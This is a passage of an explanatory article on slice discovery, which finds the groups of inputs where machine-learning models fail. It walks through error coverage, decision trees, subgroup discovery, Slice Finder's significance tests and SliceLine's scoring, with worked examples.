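# Finding the groups of inputs on which a machine-learning model fails, from metadata and features

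## What it means for a model to fail on a group of inputs

Slice discovery, or slice finding, is the search for groups of inputs on which a machine-learning model fails more often than it does on average. A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, which is the share of inputs it gets right on a test set where they know the right answers. Two models can both be 90% accurate even if one makes mistakes on all kinds of input and the other makes most of its mistakes on photographs taken at night. *Towards Accountable AI* (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018) describes a diagnostic system that is 95% accurate but highly unreliable for one under-represented group, because most of its errors fall on that group.

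*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) reports how three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, performed in spring 2017 on official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Their overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. On darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, while on lighter-skinned men it was at most 0.8% for all three. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but between 61.0% and 72.4% of the mistakes. Breaking the results down by sex alone or skin type alone would have understated the problem. IBM's error rate, for example, was 20.3% on all women and 22.4% on all darker-skinned people, both well below its 34.7% on darker-skinned women.

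Buolamwini and Gebru knew beforehand which groups they wanted to compare. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that people often don't know this. They then have to search for the groups.

### Measuring a slice

A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a description. The description uses attributes, which are recorded properties of an example, such as an age band, the length of a question, or the presence of a dog collar. Some attributes are metadata, which are stored with the example but need not be inputs to the model. For instance, a camera may store the time of each photograph, while the model receives only the pixels. Finding the slices where a model fails also requires a failure label for every example, which records whether the model got it wrong or, for some tasks, the size of its loss, a numerical measure of error.

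For example, a model might misclassify 100 of the 1,000 street photographs in a test set whose metadata record the time of day and the weather. A rule that joins two conditions with "and", such as "night and rain", is a conjunction. A rule's support is the number or share of examples that match it.

| Slice | Support | Errors | Slice error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night and rain | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
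| day and rain | 120 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| night and dry | 220 | 15 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| day and dry | 580 | 35 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| all images | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defines the last three terms. The slice error rate is the share of the slice's examples that the model gets wrong, here 40 out of 80. The base error rate is the same share for the whole set, 100 out of 1,000. Error coverage is the share of all errors that fall inside the slice, 40 out of 100. High coverage alone doesn't show that the model does badly on a slice. Dry daytime photographs account for 35% of the errors only because they make up 58% of the images, and the model does better on them than on average.

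A slice counts as a failure mode when it has a short description, an error rate well above the base rate and enough coverage to matter. The analyst chooses how far above the base rate the error rate must be. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the traditional condition, which is that a slice's average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a threshold τ. *What could go wrong?* (2024) treats its margin as a severity setting that the user chooses. Singla and colleagues also set a minimum for coverage.

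The base rate includes the slice being compared with it, so the comparison understates how much the slice differs from the rest of the inputs. This hardly matters for a small slice. The error rate outside "night and rain" is 6.5%, not far from the base rate of 10%. The effect is larger for a large slice. In *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026), Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions, each asking for a code in a set of linked tables, and got 102 right. It was wrong on 65% of the questions that needed three look-ups to get from a project to its code, and on 7.5% of those that needed one. These rates imply that the harder slice is half the test and holds 52 of the 58 errors. Its error rate is 29 points above the base rate of 36%, but 57.5 points above the rate on the other half.

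Suppose that a search of the street photographs also finds a slice of three images, "night, snow and a parked bus", and that the model gets all three wrong. The slice's error rate is 1.00 and its coverage is 0.03. Fixing all three errors would raise accuracy from 90.0% to 90.3%, whereas reducing the error rate of "night and rain" to the base rate would raise it to 93.2%. The small slice may also not be real. Three images drawn at random from this set would all be errors about once in a thousand draws, so a search that tries thousands of rules is likely to find some such slices by chance. Slice Finder directly addresses this problem, known as false discovery. Chance would produce only about 8 errors among the 80 "night and rain" images, so it does not explain the 40 found there.

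### Reading rules off a decision tree

One can list every combination of values for two attributes, but thirty attributes have too many. A common remedy is to train a decision tree, which splits the data by one attribute at a time. The tree is separate from the model under study and predicts the failure label from the attributes. Each path from its root to a leaf is a conjunction of conditions, with an error rate for the inputs that meet them. Nushi and colleagues give the example of a system that captions photographs, which fails in 95% of cases when its object detector has a precision below 0.8 and its caption ranker offers fewer than five captions that people find satisfactory.

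To choose a split, the algorithm needs a measure of how well an attribute separates failures from successes. Nushi and colleagues and Singla and colleagues both use mutual information, which is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the failure label. Uncertainty here means entropy. For a group with error rate p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and reaches its maximum of one bit at p = 0.5. The mutual information of an attribute is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, each weighted by its size.

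In the invented set, the starting entropy is H(0.10) = 0.469 bits. Splitting by weather gives 200 rainy images with an error rate of 0.25 and 800 dry ones with a rate of 0.0625. Their weighted entropy is 0.432 bits, so the split gains 0.037 bits. Splitting by time of day gives 300 night images with an error rate of 0.183 and 700 day images with a rate of 0.064, a gain of 0.022 bits. Splitting by whether the file number is odd or even would presumably gain almost nothing. The tree therefore splits on weather first, then tests the remaining attributes on the rainy images. Time of day now gains 0.163 bits, because it separates 120 day images with 10 errors from 80 night images with 40 errors, and the path to those night images, "rain, then night", is the failure mode.

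These are small amounts of information, and a tree that finds them may predict individual errors poorly. In the worst leaf, its predictions can be no better than chance. Singla and colleagues say explicitly that the purpose is to give engineers a few rules they can act on, not to predict failure.

Nushi and colleagues warn that trees frequently omit attributes correlated with those higher up. If the metadata also recorded whether the car's wipers were on, the tree would probably leave that attribute out, since it adds almost nothing after a split on rain. They suggest removing an attribute and growing the tree again, or consulting a ranking of all attributes by mutual information. The leaves of a tree also cannot overlap. *CASPER* (2026), which concerns the testing of systems built on language models, contrasts tree slices with those from broader searches, where one image may belong to both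 "night and rain" and "rain and motorway". And because the tree algorithm picks one attribute at a time, it can miss a pair that matters only in combination.

Even so, trees of this kind are in everyday use. The error-analysis tool in Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* draws one for the developer. The shade of red shows each node's error rate, the fill level shows its error coverage, and the thickness of the line leading to it shows its number of examples.

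### One wrong answer and a kind of wrong answer

Much of the work on explaining models concerns single predictions. *Controversy Rules* (Zeev-Ben-Mordehai, Duivesteijn and Pechenizkiy, 2018) summarises two popular tools: SHAP divides the credit for one prediction among the features of that case, and LIME fits a simple, readable model that approximates the original near one case. For images, saliency maps highlight the pixels that most influenced the model's output. Such a map might highlight the glare on a wet road in one of the misclassified street photographs. That would be a useful hint, but it wouldn't show how many other errors involve glare, or whether the model gets most photographs with glare right. An engineer could form an impression by looking through hundreds of maps, but Singla and colleagues object that this takes a great deal of time, and Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023)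 object in *PRIME* that the maps don't provide knowledge about the dataset as a whole.

A failure mode is a statement about a population, so it is useful only if it generalises. The rule that defines it has to hold on held-out data, examples that played no part in the search. To test this, Repantis and colleagues split their 160 questions in half. The gap between long and short look-up chains was 67 points on the half they used for selection and 48 on the other. The pattern held on both halves, as it should have, because they had built it into the questions. But the first estimate was too high, which is expected when the same data are used to choose a pattern and to measure it. On samples from two public benchmarks, none of their 48 eligible properties qualified for testing on the second half. With so few questions, though, their procedure would rarely have confirmed a true difference of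 5 to 15 points.

A group's description has to pick out the inputs that fail, because the next person has only the description to work from. If someone labels the 80 bad photographs "rain", a colleague collecting more of them will bring back mostly daytime rain, on which the model does well. Rezaei and colleagues test a description by gathering unseen images that match it and checking that the model's accuracy drops on them too. They also require descriptions to be minimal, so that removing any one condition leaves an easier group. "Night and rain" is minimal because the error rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25 without "night" and to 0.18 without "rain".

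### Ancestors in data mining

Much of this comes from subgroup discovery, which data-mining researchers have worked on since the 1990s. Subgroup discovery is the search for describable parts of a dataset in which some property of interest is unusually distributed. *Understanding Where Your Classifier Does (Not) Work* (Duivesteijn and Thaele, 2014) gives the typical example that lung cancer is more common among smokers. If the property is instead whether the model got an input wrong, the same method finds slices on which the model's errors are unusually common.

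Atzmueller's 2015 review, *Subgroup Discovery*, gives a family of scores that weigh a group's size against severity. They have the form nᵃ(t − t₀), where n is the size of the group, t is the share of its members with the property, and t₀ is the share in the whole dataset. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much size counts. With a = 0, only the difference in rates matters, and the three-image slice scores 0.9 while "night and rain" scores 0.4. With a = 1, the order reverses, with scores of 2.7 and 32. Even a = 0.5 puts the larger slice ahead.

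Leman, Feelders and Knobbe, in *Exceptional Model Mining* (2008), extended the framework from one property to relations among several, such as a correlation that is unusually strong in one group. A classifier's output and the true answer are two such quantities, so the framework can also be used to look for groups where they disagree. Duivesteijn (2013), in a thesis also titled *Exceptional Model Mining*, proposed searching for groups in which a classifier performs very poorly or particularly well, though the thesis's worked examples fit new simple models to each group. SCaPE, a method published by Duivesteijn and Thaele in 2014, takes an already trained classifier and the ground truth. It applies to classifiers that give each record a score for belonging to the positive class. For each record that is actually positive, SCaPE counts the negative records that the classifier scored higher.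 It then compares the average count inside a group with the average over the whole dataset.

They ran it with single-condition rules and a minimum support of 1%. On a standard dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the worst group was the odourless mushrooms, with an average count of about 15 against 0.46 overall. This difficulty makes sense, because earlier studies had published rules linking the absence of odour to edible mushrooms and, in combination with other traits, to poisonous ones. On simulated data from a telescope that must distinguish gamma rays from protons, the worst groups were particle showers whose reconstructed path ran far from the star or nebula under observation. The simulation sends every gamma ray straight from that source, so the classifier had seen hardly any gamma rays in those groups.

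SCaPE found no bad group in a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions, and Duivesteijn and Thaele concluded that the errors there are spread evenly. That conclusion may be premature, because the measure counts negatives rather than taking their proportion. A random half of any dataset would therefore show about half the overall loss, so a group has to be much worse than average to score above zero.

### Where the attributes come from

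Trees and subgroup discovery both start from a table of attributes, and their rules can use only the attributes recorded in it. The portraits in *Gender Shades* came without skin types. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the faces on a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and a surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive values. Without these labels, no algorithm could have returned "darker-skinned women" as a slice, however large the gap in error rates. Singla and colleagues sort earlier methods by the source of their attributes, into those that are given the attributes, those that let a user define them by querying text, and those that rely on crowd workers or on signals from inside the system.

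Repantis and colleagues insist that an auditor fix the list of properties before looking at any errors in the data used for selection, because a property invented after reading the errors will tend to fit them whether or not it means anything. Other methods have to look at the errors to get started, and need fresh data later to make up for it. For each method, it therefore matters who supplies the attributes, and whether they do so before the search, during it, or only after a cluster of failures has turned up and needs a name.

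## Slice Finder: searching the columns of a table

Attributes are easiest to get when the data are already in a table. A lender's records hold each applicant's age, occupation and marital status, and every column can supply conditions for a rule. Researchers at Brown University and Google began developing Slice Finder, a tool that searches such columns for slices on which a model does badly. Chung, Kraska and colleagues presented a first version in a short paper, *Slice Finder*, in February 2018. Their longer paper, *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), adds significance tests, a decision-tree search, and experiments.

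### Preparing the table

The tool needs the model, a loss function and a validation table, which holds examples with known right answers. It uses only the model's outputs, so the model can be of any type. A common choice of loss function is log loss, which is −ln p when the model gives probability p to the right answer. A model that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 on every example. A probability of 0.9 for the right answer gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss than small errors do. Other scores also work. For example, if the score is a new model's loss minus the old model's loss, the search finds slices that an update would harm.

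Before searching, Slice Finder cuts numeric columns into ranges, such as age 20 to 30, because few people in a table share an exact value for something like income. In a column with many categories, it keeps the most frequent values and merges the rest into "other values". Otherwise a column of customer numbers would produce a separate slice for every customer. *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022), a later system from Google, uses typical settings. It keeps the 100 most frequent categories and cuts each numeric column into ranges that each hold 10% of the examples.

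Even after this step, many slices remain. A table with 14 columns of ten values each has 140 slices with one condition, 9,100 with two and 364,000 with three.

### Two tests for a problematic slice

Slice Finder compares each slice S with its counterpart S′, which consists of all the other examples. A slice is problematic if it passes two tests. The effect size measures how large the gap in loss is:

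φ = √2 × (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(s²_S + s²_S′).

Here μ is the average loss in a group and s² is the variance of the individual losses, so φ measures the gap in standard deviations. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The user chooses a threshold T, which is 0.4 in several of the experiments.

Welch's t-test then checks whether the gap could easily be an accident of sampling. Its statistic is

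t = (μ_S − μ_S′) / √(s²_S / |S| + s²_S′ / |S′|),

where |S| is the number of examples in the slice. The denominator estimates how much the gap would vary from one sample to another. Chung and colleagues prefer Welch's version to the better-known Student's t-test because a slice and its counterpart usually differ in both size and variance.

Neither test is enough alone. If two groups have 15,000 examples each, an effect size of 0.03 gives t = 2.6, which is significant at the 1% level, but an effect that small has no practical interest. And a slice with only a few examples can show a large effect by chance.

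The choice of counterpart also affects the effect size. Chung and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. People in professional occupations have a higher loss than men (0.45 against 0.41) but a smaller effect size (0.18 against 0.28). This is because men are compared with women, whose loss is only 0.22, while people in professional occupations are compared with everyone else, whose loss is about 0.33.

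In the invented set of street photographs, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, "night and rain" has an effect size of 1.10 and a t of 7.7, so it easily passes both tests. The slice of three images that the model gets wrong also passes, with an effect size of 4.3 and a t of 96. These values are so high because three identical losses have a variance of zero, so the formula treats the slice's average as if it were known exactly. Log loss makes a variance of exactly zero unlikely, but a t-test on three examples is still unreliable. Requiring a minimum slice size is a simple safeguard. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025), a later search method, uses a minimum of 20 examples in its main comparison.

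Slice Finder ranks problematic slices by fewest conditions, then by largest size, then by largest effect, and returns the first k. It drops a slice if a rule with only some of the same conditions already passes both tests. Chung and colleagues considered a weighted score of size and severity, like those used in subgroup discovery, but thought users would find the weights hard to set. The returned slices are therefore the simplest and broadest that clear the threshold, and may not include the worst ones.

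### The lattice search

The main search arranges the slices in a lattice. One-condition slices are at the top, and each slice leads to the slices below it that add one more condition. The search goes down one level at a time:

1. Slice Finder forms every one-condition slice and computes its effect size. Slices that reach T become candidates, and the others go on a list of non-problematic slices.
2. It takes the candidates in the order given above and tests each for significance. A slice that passes goes into the results, and a slice that fails joins the non-problematic list.
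3. If the results contain k slices, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, it expands the slices on the non-problematic list by one condition, leaving out any new slice that lies inside a problematic one already found. It then repeats the tests on the new level.

Slice Finder expands a slice in this way only if it has not proved problematic, because the user would gain little from also seeing the slices inside a problematic one, which are smaller and have longer descriptions.

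On the street photographs, this search can miss "night and rain", the group where the failures are concentrated. "Rain" alone has an effect size of 0.53, so with T at 0.4 the search returns "rain" and doesn't test any group inside it. "Night" has an effect size of 0.37, so the search does expand it, but it skips "night and rain" because that group lies inside "rain". If the user raises T to 0.6, neither single condition qualifies and the search finds "night and rain". A search of the *Gender Shades* portraits could likewise report "women" and "darker-skinned people" and never test "darker-skinned women".

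Slice Finder's interface has a slider for the threshold T, next to a plot of the slices by size and effect size. Slice Finder keeps the slices it has already examined, so lowering T requires no new search. Moving the slider and breaking down each returned slice by the remaining columns are both sensible precautions here.

The rule that creates this blind spot also makes the search faster. On census data, Liu and colleagues compared a search using the same rule with one that checks all combinations of up to three conditions. The rule reduced the number of slices from 63,861 to 29,079 and roughly halved the computing time. Also expanding the slices with the lowest p-values first brought the time down to about an eighth of the original. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real difference.) All three searches found between 303 and 374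 significant slices. DivExplorer and SliceLine do not use this rule. DivExplorer examines every sufficiently large slice, while SliceLine skips only slices that are too small or that provably cannot rank among the worst.

Slice Finder can also search with a decision tree that predicts which examples the model gets wrong. It grows the tree one level at a time and applies the same tests and ordering to the slices at each level. The tree can choose its own cut-points in numeric columns, but it cannot return overlapping slices because each split separates the examples. Suppose a model does badly on people in Germany and on people with a bachelor's degree. The lattice search can report both groups. A tree that splits on country first can report the degree holders only as two slices, one inside Germany and one outside, each with a longer rule and fewer examples.

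### Slices that look bad by chance

Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% on every slice, and each slice has 50 examples. A slice will have 5 errors on average, but about 2.5% of slices will have 10 or more by chance, which is an observed error rate of at least 20%. A search through 1,000 such slices will therefore find about 25 that look at least twice as bad as they are. With 500 examples in each slice, chance would practically never produce an error rate that high.

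Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. A test at the 5% level reports an effect in about one in twenty of the cases where there is none. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) gives the example of 100,000 spurious patterns, of which 5,000 would pass. Many of the reported effects can still be false when some real ones are present. In *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016) consider an analyst who tests 100 possible correlations, 10 of which are real, with a test that detects a real one 80% of the time. The analyst will report about 13 correlations, about 5 of them false.

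The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 slices, a level of 5% becomes 0.005%, and a slice of 50 examples needs 16 errors to count as significant instead of 10. This removes nearly all the false discoveries, but it also removes real ones. A slice with a true error rate of 30%, three times the base rate, would reach 10 errors 96% of the time but 16 only 43% of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries among all discoveries, but it needs all the p-values before it can accept any slice. In Slice Finder, the number of tests isn't known in advance, because the search stops once it has k slices and the user may then ask for more.

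Chung and colleagues therefore use alpha-investing, a method from Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing*. The procedure starts with some "wealth", such as 0.05, and each test puts part of it at risk. A failed test at significance level a reduces the wealth by a/(1 − a). A successful one increases it, often by the starting amount, and later tests can use the increase. Slice Finder risks all its wealth on each test because it assumes that the large slices, which it tests first, are the most likely to be real. With a wealth of 0.05, it can run the first test at a level of 0.0476. If the slice passes, the wealth rises to 0.10, but if it fails, the rule taken literally leaves no wealth and no later slice can pass, so the order of the tests matters a great deal.

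Foster and Stine proved that alpha-investing limits the marginal false discovery rate, which is roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. They acknowledge that this is a weaker criterion than the ordinary false discovery rate, which is the expected value of the ratio itself. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that the two can be very different when results vary a lot. Suppose half of all searches return 99 real slices and the other half return a single false one. The marginal rate is 0.5 divided by 50, or 1%, even though half of the searches return only a false slice.

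Slice Finder's use of the method has a more serious problem. According to *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), the proof assumes that the chance of a false discovery at each test, given the earlier results, is no higher than the level of that test. Slice Finder first discards every slice with a small effect size, then tests the rest on the same data. Of the 1,000 harmless slices in the earlier example, a threshold of 0.28 removes all but the 25 or so with at least 10 errors, and 10 errors out of 50 are also enough to pass Welch's test at the 5% level. Alpha-investing would therefore run about 25 tests, all of them would pass, and its wealth would grow with each false discovery. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* cautions against this kind of filter and reports the suggestion that the quantity used for filtering should be independent of the later test when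 there is no real effect. Overlap between slices is also a problem, because a chance cluster of errors in one slice tends to raise the error rates of slices that overlap it.

A simpler remedy is to measure the slices again on held-out data. The analyst searches one part of the table for slices that look bad, then computes their error rates on another part. If the 25 false discoveries each get 50 new examples, their average error rate will return to 10%, and on average, fewer than one will show 20% again. The correction for multiple testing then covers only 25 tests instead of 1,000. It also no longer matters how the analyst chose the slices. *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, calls it malpractice to choose groups for testing after inspecting the results. A user who moves a slider and tests again on the same table is doing this.

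Siegl and colleagues tested slices this way, dividing each dataset into four parts for training, search, significance testing and final evaluation. For each slice, they drew 1,000 random subsets of the testing part, with the same size and the same balance of positive and negative cases as the slice, and counted how many the model performed at least as badly on. On the Adult census data, a search for the largest drop in performance returned five slices averaging 27 examples each, and none passed the held-out test. When the score also rewarded size and balance and penalised redundant rules, 77 of the top 100 slices passed.

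However, holding out data leaves less for the search. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) points out that halving a dataset makes some real patterns undetectable, because each half contains only about half of the examples that match them. In the smallest dataset that Siegl and colleagues report, with 690 credit applications, the same search found 41 slices, and none passed. There may have been nothing to find, or too few applications to tell.

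### The experiments

Nobody knows all the true problematic slices in a real dataset, so Chung and colleagues planted some. They first made an artificial table with two columns and a model that classified it perfectly. Then they chose random slices, some of them overlapping, and flipped each label in them with a probability of 50%. They left the model unchanged, so its expected accuracy on these slices fell to 50%. They scored each search by the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned examples that belong to a planted slice) and recall (the share of examples in planted slices that the search returns).

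The lattice search did consistently better than the decision tree, mainly because it could return overlapping slices. Both did far better than clustering, which groups similar examples without regard to the model's errors. The ranking was similar when Chung and colleagues planted slices in the census data. The scores were lower, partly because the data probably contain other problematic slices, and a search was penalized for finding them. The test suits the lattice search because every planted fault is a conjunction of column values. It shows that the search can find faults of this form, but not how common they are in practice.

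The other experiments used the existing errors of two random forests, models that combine many decision trees. One predicted income from 30,000 census records with 15 columns. The other detected fraud in card transactions. Only 492 of 284,000 transactions were fraudulent, so Chung and colleagues kept those and 492 legitimate ones. Clusters had an average effect size of about zero on these datasets, so grouping similar examples did little to show where the models failed. On the fraud data, the tree used to search for slices found at most seven problematic ones before its leaves became too small to split.

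The top five slices from each search of the census data were as follows.

| Search | Slice | Examples | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | married to a civilian spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Lattice | husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Lattice | wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Lattice | capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Lattice | capital gain of 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |
| Tree | married to a civilian spouse | 14,065 | 0.58 |
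| Tree | other marital status, capital gain from 7,298 to 8,614, education level below 13 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Tree | other marital status, smaller capital gain, education level 13 or above, aged 28 or over, over 44 hours a week | 855 | 0.43 |
| Tree | other marital status, smaller capital gain, education level 13 or above, under 28, capital loss above 2,231, further conditions | 5 | 1.07 |
| Tree | other marital status, smaller capital gain, education level above 15, aged 28 or over, under 44 hours a week | 101 | 0.47 |

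The lattice slices are much easier to read than the tree's. But the first three amount to one finding, since husbands and wives together number 13,869, almost as many as the married people. The tree avoids this repetition, but its rules have four or more conditions, and two of the rules cover only seven and five people.

Those tiny slices appear in the list partly because Chung and colleagues assumed that every slice was statistically significant in most of their experiments, including those on planted slices, the comparisons of size and speed, and the table above. They examined significance separately on the census data, where they compared alpha-investing with the Bonferroni correction and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and report that alpha-investing was slightly more accurate than both. Their account is hard to follow in places, because they describe Bonferroni as conservative but also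 say it has a high false discovery rate. In their view, the main advantage of alpha-investing is that it works when the number of tests is unknown.

Liu and colleagues also test slices for significance by repeated random resampling, and accept a slice if its p-value is below 0.01. At that threshold, several hundred of the 63,861 slices in their full census search could pass by chance alone. The search reported 303 after removing those that lay inside another significant slice. The count alone is therefore not evidence that many of the 303 are real, though they may be.

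For larger tables, Chung and colleagues suggest searching a random sample. On 1/128 of the census data, both searches reached a relative accuracy of 0.88, which means that their slices largely covered the same examples as the slices from the full table. The search was about a hundred times faster. The sample has about 234 people, of whom some 110 would be married, so the search can easily find the married slice, which accounts for most of the examples in the slices. But the sample would contain on average less than one of the 94 people with a capital gain of 3,103. Sampling can therefore find broad problems quickly, but it is a poor way to rule out narrow ones.

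The speed experiments also show how strongly the ordering favours single conditions. On the census data, the lattice search moved to two-condition slices only when the user asked for at least 70 results. Judging by the table, which ranks one-condition slices by size, every slice after the third has fewer than 100 examples. If the runs used similar thresholds, a user would have to go through dozens of tiny slices before seeing one with two conditions, even if it covered thousands of people.

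### Difficult groups and unfair models

A slice can have a high loss even when the model can't do better on it, because some outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose that 45% of married people earn more than $50,000 and only 6% of the others do. A model that used just these percentages as its predictions would have a log loss of 0.69 on the married people and 0.23 on the rest. Chung and colleagues take the high loss on married people as a sign that the model can be improved there, but testing this would require trying more data or better features.

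Chung and colleagues also propose Slice Finder as a first check for unfair treatment. Their standard is equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. In the income example, these are the share of high earners that the model identifies and the share of low earners that it mistakes for high earners. A difference in accuracy doesn't imply a difference in these rates, although Chung and colleagues argue that it does. If the model identifies 60% of high earners and misclassifies 5% of low earners in both groups, its accuracy is 79% where high earners make up 45% of the group and 93% where they make up 6%. Two groups can also have equal accuracy but unequal rates. Slice Finder can suggest groups to examine, but someone still has to compute the two rates.

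### When the columns are not good enough

A rule is hard to interpret when the meaning of its columns is unclear. Most columns in the fraud data have anonymous names, such as V1 and V25. One of the top lattice slices contains the 28 transactions with V1 between 1.13 and 1.74 and V25 between 0.48 and 0.71. Chung and colleagues call such slices harder to interpret but still reasonable. An engineer could use the rule to select similar transactions from the same database, but a fraud analyst couldn't learn from it what the transactions have in common or what kind of data to collect, which are the main reasons for wanting a description.

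The cut-points can hide a slice even when the column is meaningful. Suppose that 1,000 people are spread evenly over the ages 20 to 69, and that a model is wrong on 40% of those aged 25 to 34 and on 10% of everyone else. A range from 25 to 34 would have an effect size of 0.74. If the preparation step cuts the column at 20, 30, 40 and so on, the failing group is split evenly between two ranges. Each has an error rate of 25% and an effect size of 0.29, so neither reaches the threshold of 0.4. Adding conditions on other columns won't restore the group, because a conjunction can only narrow a range, not join two. Repeating the search with shifted or wider ranges would help, but it would also require more tests. Chung and colleagues list finding better ranges and merging slices as future work.

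The capital gains in the census results show the opposite problem. Most people have a gain of zero, and the lattice search treated 3,103 and 4,386 as separate values. A reader can't tell from these slices whether the model performs poorly on those exact amounts or on moderate gains in general.

Finally, the table may not contain the cause of the errors. If a faulty camera took the street photographs that the model gets wrong, and nobody recorded which camera took each photograph, the search can't return a rule based on the camera. It might return nothing, or it might return a rule based on a related column, such as the district where the camera was mostly used. That rule could pick out errors in held-out data from the same period, then stop working when the camera moves.

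*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes low-accuracy groups of chest X-rays that a search of the columns would have missed, however many combinations it tried. Breaking down a classifier's results by the available metadata revealed no group with an accuracy below 60%. A method that did not rely on the metadata consistently found such groups, while accuracy on most groups was around 90%. The low-accuracy groups shared visual features but did not correspond well to sex, age or ethnicity.

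## SliceLine and DivExplorer: checking every sufficiently large group

Slice Finder can miss "night and rain" because it doesn't subdivide "rain" once "rain" has passed its tests. Two methods avoid this problem. *SliceLine* (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) finds the slices that score highest on a measure combining error and size. *Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) presents DivExplorer, which lists every slice above a minimum size and how far the model's behaviour there departs from its average. Both searches are exact, meaning they give the same answer as checking every conjunction that meets the minimum size.

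### How many conjunctions there are

A conjunction either leaves a column out or fixes it to one of its values, so a table with m columns of d values each has (d + 1)ᵐ − 1 conjunctions. With fourteen columns of ten values, that is about 380 trillion, and a fifteenth column would multiply the number by eleven.

Nearly all of these conjunctions match few rows or none. Each row matches only 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 of them, because for each of the 14 columns, a matching conjunction either requires the row's own value or omits the column. If a slice must contain at least 1% of the rows, at most 100 × 16,383 slices (about 1.6 million) can qualify, however long the table is. The actual number is often far smaller. In census data with 11 columns, Pastor and colleagues found 4,534 slices that each held at least 5% of the people.

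Both methods use an idea from frequent-itemset mining to find the large slices without trying all the others. Data-mining researchers developed frequent-itemset mining in the 1990s to find products that many customers buy together. The number of customers who buy bread, butter and jam can't exceed the number who buy bread and butter. Similarly, adding a condition to a rule can't make its slice larger. If only 20 photographs match "night and snow" and the minimum is 32, the search can discard that slice and every longer rule that contains both conditions.

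Error rates, by contrast, can rise or fall when a condition is added. In the invented street photographs, the error rate for "rain" is 0.25. Adding "night" raises it to 0.50, and adding "day" lowers it to 0.08. So a search can't discard a slice just because its error rate is low. DivExplorer counts the errors in every slice that is large enough. SliceLine also skips some of these, by working out the highest score any slice inside them could reach.

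### SliceLine's score

For a slice S in a table of n rows, the score is

score = α × (ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1),

where ē_S is the average error in the slice, ē is the average error in the whole table, and |S| is the number of rows in the slice. The first term rewards a high error and the second penalises a small size. The weight α sets the balance between them. The whole table always scores zero.

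Suppose a table has 10,000 rows, the average error is 0.1 and α is 0.95. A slice of 500 rows with an error rate of 0.3 scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 19 = 0.95. A slice of 100 rows with an error rate of 0.5 scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 99 = −1.15, so it ranks lower despite its higher error rate. With the same α, "night and rain" scores 3.2 in the street photographs, "rain" scores 1.2 and "night" scores 0.7, so SliceLine would rank "night and rain" first.

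Chung and colleagues had avoided weighted scores because they considered them hard to set, and α does need care. When α is 0.5 or below, SliceLine returns nothing, because it returns only slices with positive scores and no slice can score more than zero. This is because a slice's relative error, ē_S / ē, equals its error coverage multiplied by n / |S|. Coverage can't exceed 1, so the relative error can't exceed n / |S|. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe 0.5 as the balanced setting, at which doubling the relative error makes up for halving the size. It is also the default, both in the paper's pseudocode and in the version of SliceLine that the Apache Software Foundation distributes with SystemDS, its machine-learning system. Sagadeeva and Boehm set α to 0.95 for most of their experiments.

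SliceLine also requires each slice to have a minimum support, by default 1% of the rows or 32 rows, whichever is larger. The user chooses K, the number of slices to return.

### Ruling out slices without counting them

A slice with L conditions has L parents, which are the slices that result from removing one condition. "Night, rain and motorway" has the parents "night and rain", "night and motorway" and "rain and motorway". Every row in the slice is also in each of its parents, so SliceLine knows the following before it looks at the data:

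- The slice has no more rows than its smallest parent.
- Its total error is no larger than the smallest total among its parents.
- No single row in it has a larger error than the smallest of its parents' maximum errors.

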